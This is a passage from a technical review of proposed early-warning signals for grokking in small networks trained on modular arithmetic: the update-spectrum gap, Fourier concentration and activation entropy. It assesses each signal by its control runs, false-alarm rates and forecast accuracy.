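The order of events can also differ between tasks. Xu found that the share of the weights' movement along its main direction fell before grokking on modular arithmetic and the Dyck bracket task, but after grokking on SCAN. The cause of a signal may change during a run. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) argues that gradients drive the leading update direction until the network groks, and that weight decay maintains the gap in the update spectrum afterwards. A measurement that covers steps before and after grokking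 would mix the two effects.

Mehendale and Chopra's transformers show why control runs need the same weight decay as the runs that grok. At step 5,000, before any of them had generalized, 99% of the squared norm of $W_{\rm in}$ lay in 73.5 directions on average in the runs that would later grok, and in 75 directions in the run with the same decay that never grokked. The count was 92 directions with a decay of 0.3 and 113 with a decay of 0.1.

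Some apparent signatures of a generalizing circuit also appear in runs that never generalize. In the transformers that grokked, attention wrote its results into nearly the same directions that $W_{\rm in}$ read from, with an overlap of 0.92 (identical directions give 1 and random directions give 0.25). The overlap was also high, between 0.84 and 0.95, in the transformers that never grokked.

A random baseline also has to go through the same steps as the real measurement. Xu trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations with a few active features out of 512, and compared the 20 features that changed most when the weights moved along each leading update direction. The feature sets for pairs of directions overlapped by 0.25 to 0.60, far above the 0.02 expected for random sets of 20. But moving the weights in random directions gave average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.83,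 depending on the operation, so the overlap wasn't specific to the leading directions.

### The update gap in 36 runs

Xu also tested whether the gap between the second and third eigenvalues of recent weight updates narrows only when a network groks. The runs covered six operations modulo 97, two weight decay settings and three seeds. Two of the operations, *a*² + *ab* + *b*² and *a*³ + *ab*, count as non-grokking because the network didn't reach 95% test accuracy on them within 5,000 steps.

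| Operations | Weight decay | Grokked within 5,000 steps | Runs in which the gap narrowed | Average narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, *a*² + *b*² | 1 | yes | 12 of 12 | 40-fold |
| The same four | 0 | no | 0 of 12 | 1.2-fold |
| *a*² + *ab* + *b*², *a*³ + *ab* | 1 | no | 1 of 6 | 1.5-fold |
| The same two | 0 | no | 0 of 6 | 1.1-fold |

The runs without decay on the first four operations also didn't grok, so, as in Xu's singular-value tests on Dyck and SCAN, they can't show whether the lack of decay or the failure to grok matters. Only the six runs on the non-grokking operations with a decay of 1 separate the two explanations. If decay alone narrowed the gap, it should have narrowed in all six, but it narrowed in only one, so decay alone doesn't seem to be enough.

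Six runs can't determine the false-alarm rate, however. If the true rate is *q*, the probability of seeing at most one false alarm is

$$(1-q)^6 + 6q\,(1-q)^5,$$

which is still 2.5% when *q* is 0.64. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 64%. Bringing the upper limit below 10% would take at least 36 such runs without a single false alarm. The six runs also cover only two operations, so the result could depend on something particular to those tasks.

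The single exception is unclear. In the table it belongs to a non-grokking operation trained with decay, and the gap narrowed at step 41,700. An operation that fails to grok within 5,000 steps could still grok by step 41,700, in which case the signal would have been correct. The average in that row is also hard to reconcile with the count. If six runs average 1.5-fold, their sum is 9, so none of them can have narrowed 15-fold, the smallest value among the grokking runs.

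Xu's March paper instead reports the only exception as a run on *x*² + *y*² without weight decay that grokked late. If that version is right, there were no false alarms in the six runs with decay, and the upper limit falls to 46%. The exception would then support using the gap as a signal, because the gap narrowed in a network that generalized without decay.

Deciding what counts as narrowing is also harder than the table makes it look. On Dyck and SCAN, the gap narrowed in the runs without weight decay too, but gradually, and the March paper doesn't count these declines as detections. The rule for telling a gradual decline from a sharp one has to be fixed before anyone looks at which runs grokked. A control run has no grokking step, so it's best to measure its gap over the same steps as in a matching run that groks. Better controls would keep the operation and decay setting the same across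 all runs, with some runs failing to grok because they have too little data or an unlucky seed.

### The Fourier concentration test

In the generalizing solution to modular addition, each hidden neuron reads its input number as a single cosine wave. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether the appearance of these waves can warn of grokking without test data. They took each neuron's weights for the first number, computed their Fourier transform, and scaled the magnitudes so that their squares sum to 1. They then averaged the sum of the fourth powers over the 128 neurons of their MLP:

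$$\frac{1}{128}\sum_{k=1}^{128}\sum_{f=0}^{96}\hat w_k(f)^4.$$

A neuron tuned to one frequency scores 1/2, because its power splits equally between *f* and its mirror image, 97 − *f*. Unstructured weights score about 0.02 to 0.03. For the transformer, the score was computed on the embedding. Doshi and colleagues had already found that the score rises during grokking.

The detector averages the score over a baseline period at the start of training and fires when the score is three standard deviations above that average. The lead is the median number of steps between the alarm and grokking. The table also gives results for the gradient norm. With a baseline of 10,000 steps, only nine transformers grokked late enough for an early alarm to be possible.

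| Network and signal | Baseline (steps) | Early alarms in grokking runs | Alarms in runs that never generalize | Lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, Fourier concentration | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| MLP, Fourier concentration | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| MLP, Fourier concentration | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Transformer, Fourier concentration | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
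| Transformer, Fourier concentration | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 1,000 |
| MLP, gradient norm | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| MLP, gradient norm | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| MLP, gradient norm | 10,000 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 |

Fourier concentration rises thousands of steps before generalization in every grokking run, but it also rises in all five MLPs trained on random labels and in all seven transformers that never grokked. Detecting a rise therefore gives no information about whether a network will generalize. In the MLP, the detector fires as soon as the baseline ends, so the lead is always 12,500 steps minus the length of the baseline.

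As noted earlier, some of these transformers might have grokked with more training. Even then, the alarm wouldn't have given a usable date.

Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of signal, baseline and threshold on the MLP. Only one, which used the gradient norm with a baseline of 5,000 steps, gave early alarms in every grokking run and no false ones. The gradient norm failed with the other two baselines. The paper calls the result exploratory. The next step would be to keep these settings and test them on new seeds.

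### An intervention on activation entropy

Truong and colleagues went further than detection in their April study of spectral entropy and tried to change their signal directly. It measures activations, not weights, so computing it takes training inputs as well as a checkpoint. They collected the activations that the last layer reads, computed the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, and divided these by their sum to get shares $p_k$. The normalized entropy is

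$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln d},$$

where *d* is the number of activations. It is 1 when the activations vary equally in every direction and 0 when they vary along only one.

In ten transformers trained on 20% of the sums modulo 97, the entropy had fallen from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%. The entropy at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so at least one run grokked without its entropy having fallen to 0.609. This contradicts Truong and colleagues, who treat 0.609 as a threshold that every run crossed before generalizing. Their other measure, a drop of more than 0.05 within five evaluations, came before grokking in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average.

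To test for a cause, they blended each example's activations with 10% of another's before computing the loss, which stops the activations from concentrating in a few directions. In further runs, they also rescaled the weights so that the norm followed the same path as in normal training.

| Condition | Runs that grokked | Average grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
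| Mixed activations | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixed activations, norm matched | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

The norm-matched runs show that mixing does not delay grokking only by changing the weight norm. However, matching the norm added about 3,200 steps to the delay, so the norm or the rescaling seems to matter too. A run with rescaling but no mixing would help show how much. The average for the matched runs leaves out the two that didn't grok within 50,000 steps, so it understates the delay.

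The evidence that entropy itself controls the delay is weaker. Truong and colleagues report that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten mixed runs grokked, so a network can generalize without crossing it. Mixing also makes the network predict one example's answer from a blend of two, which could slow learning regardless of the entropy. They acknowledge that mixing may have side effects on the gradients and on Adam's averages. A disturbance of similar strength that doesn't change the entropy would test whether these other effects explain the delay.

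They also report false alarms. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 41, the entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They attribute this to the architecture, but the MLPs in their June study did grok at this modulus.

The forecasts of the grokking step are less accurate than they look. The formula makes the remaining time proportional to the 1.65 power of the entropy's distance from the threshold. The average error is 4.1%, or 3.2% when each run is predicted from the other nine, but both figures are for forecasts made at the last step before grokking. Because evaluations are 200 steps apart, simply forecasting at that step that the network is about to grok would give an error of only about 1.4%.

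Before then, the 95% interval for a forecast is about ±6,000 steps. The grokking steps had a standard deviation of roughly 4,000, judging by the interval given for their mean, so guessing the average of earlier runs would give about ±8,000. The formula is therefore only somewhat more precise than that guess. Truong and colleagues fitted it only to runs that grokked, and it predicts a finite grokking step for any network whose entropy is above the threshold, including one that will never generalize.

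### Controls for each statistic

| Statistic | Controls so far | Main controls still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | norm held fixed; logit scale changed at a fixed norm; generalization while the norm rises | same-decay runs that never generalize; longer 64-bit runs at high norms |
| Cycles in the last-layer norm | rounding error removed; generalization without cycles | a test of whether networks without decay still grok once the rounding error is gone |
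| Rank that rises in steps | different starting scales and optimizers | random labels; blocking a new direction |
| Rank that falls | new seeds and tasks; random labels; one same-decay run that never grokked; no decay; rank caps against a factorized control | more same-decay runs that never grok; preventing the late fall |
| Tail exponent α | layers reset or randomized | runs with equal norm, decay and length that do and don't generalize |
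| Correlation traps | traps replaced with random vectors; a run with traps but little loss of accuracy | replication by another group; random labels; a larger epsilon from the peak onwards |
| Distance from initialization | random labels; different widths | same-decay runs that never generalize, with the remaining starting weights subtracted |
| Gap in the update spectrum | no decay; operations that don't grok despite decay | the same operation with and without grokking at equal decay; random labels; an intervention on the gap |
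| Fourier concentration | random labels; transformers that never grok | none needed to reject it as a warning |
| Entropy of activations | activations mixed with the norm matched; an MLP that never grokked | transformers that never grok; norm matching without mixing; a disturbance that leaves entropy unchanged |
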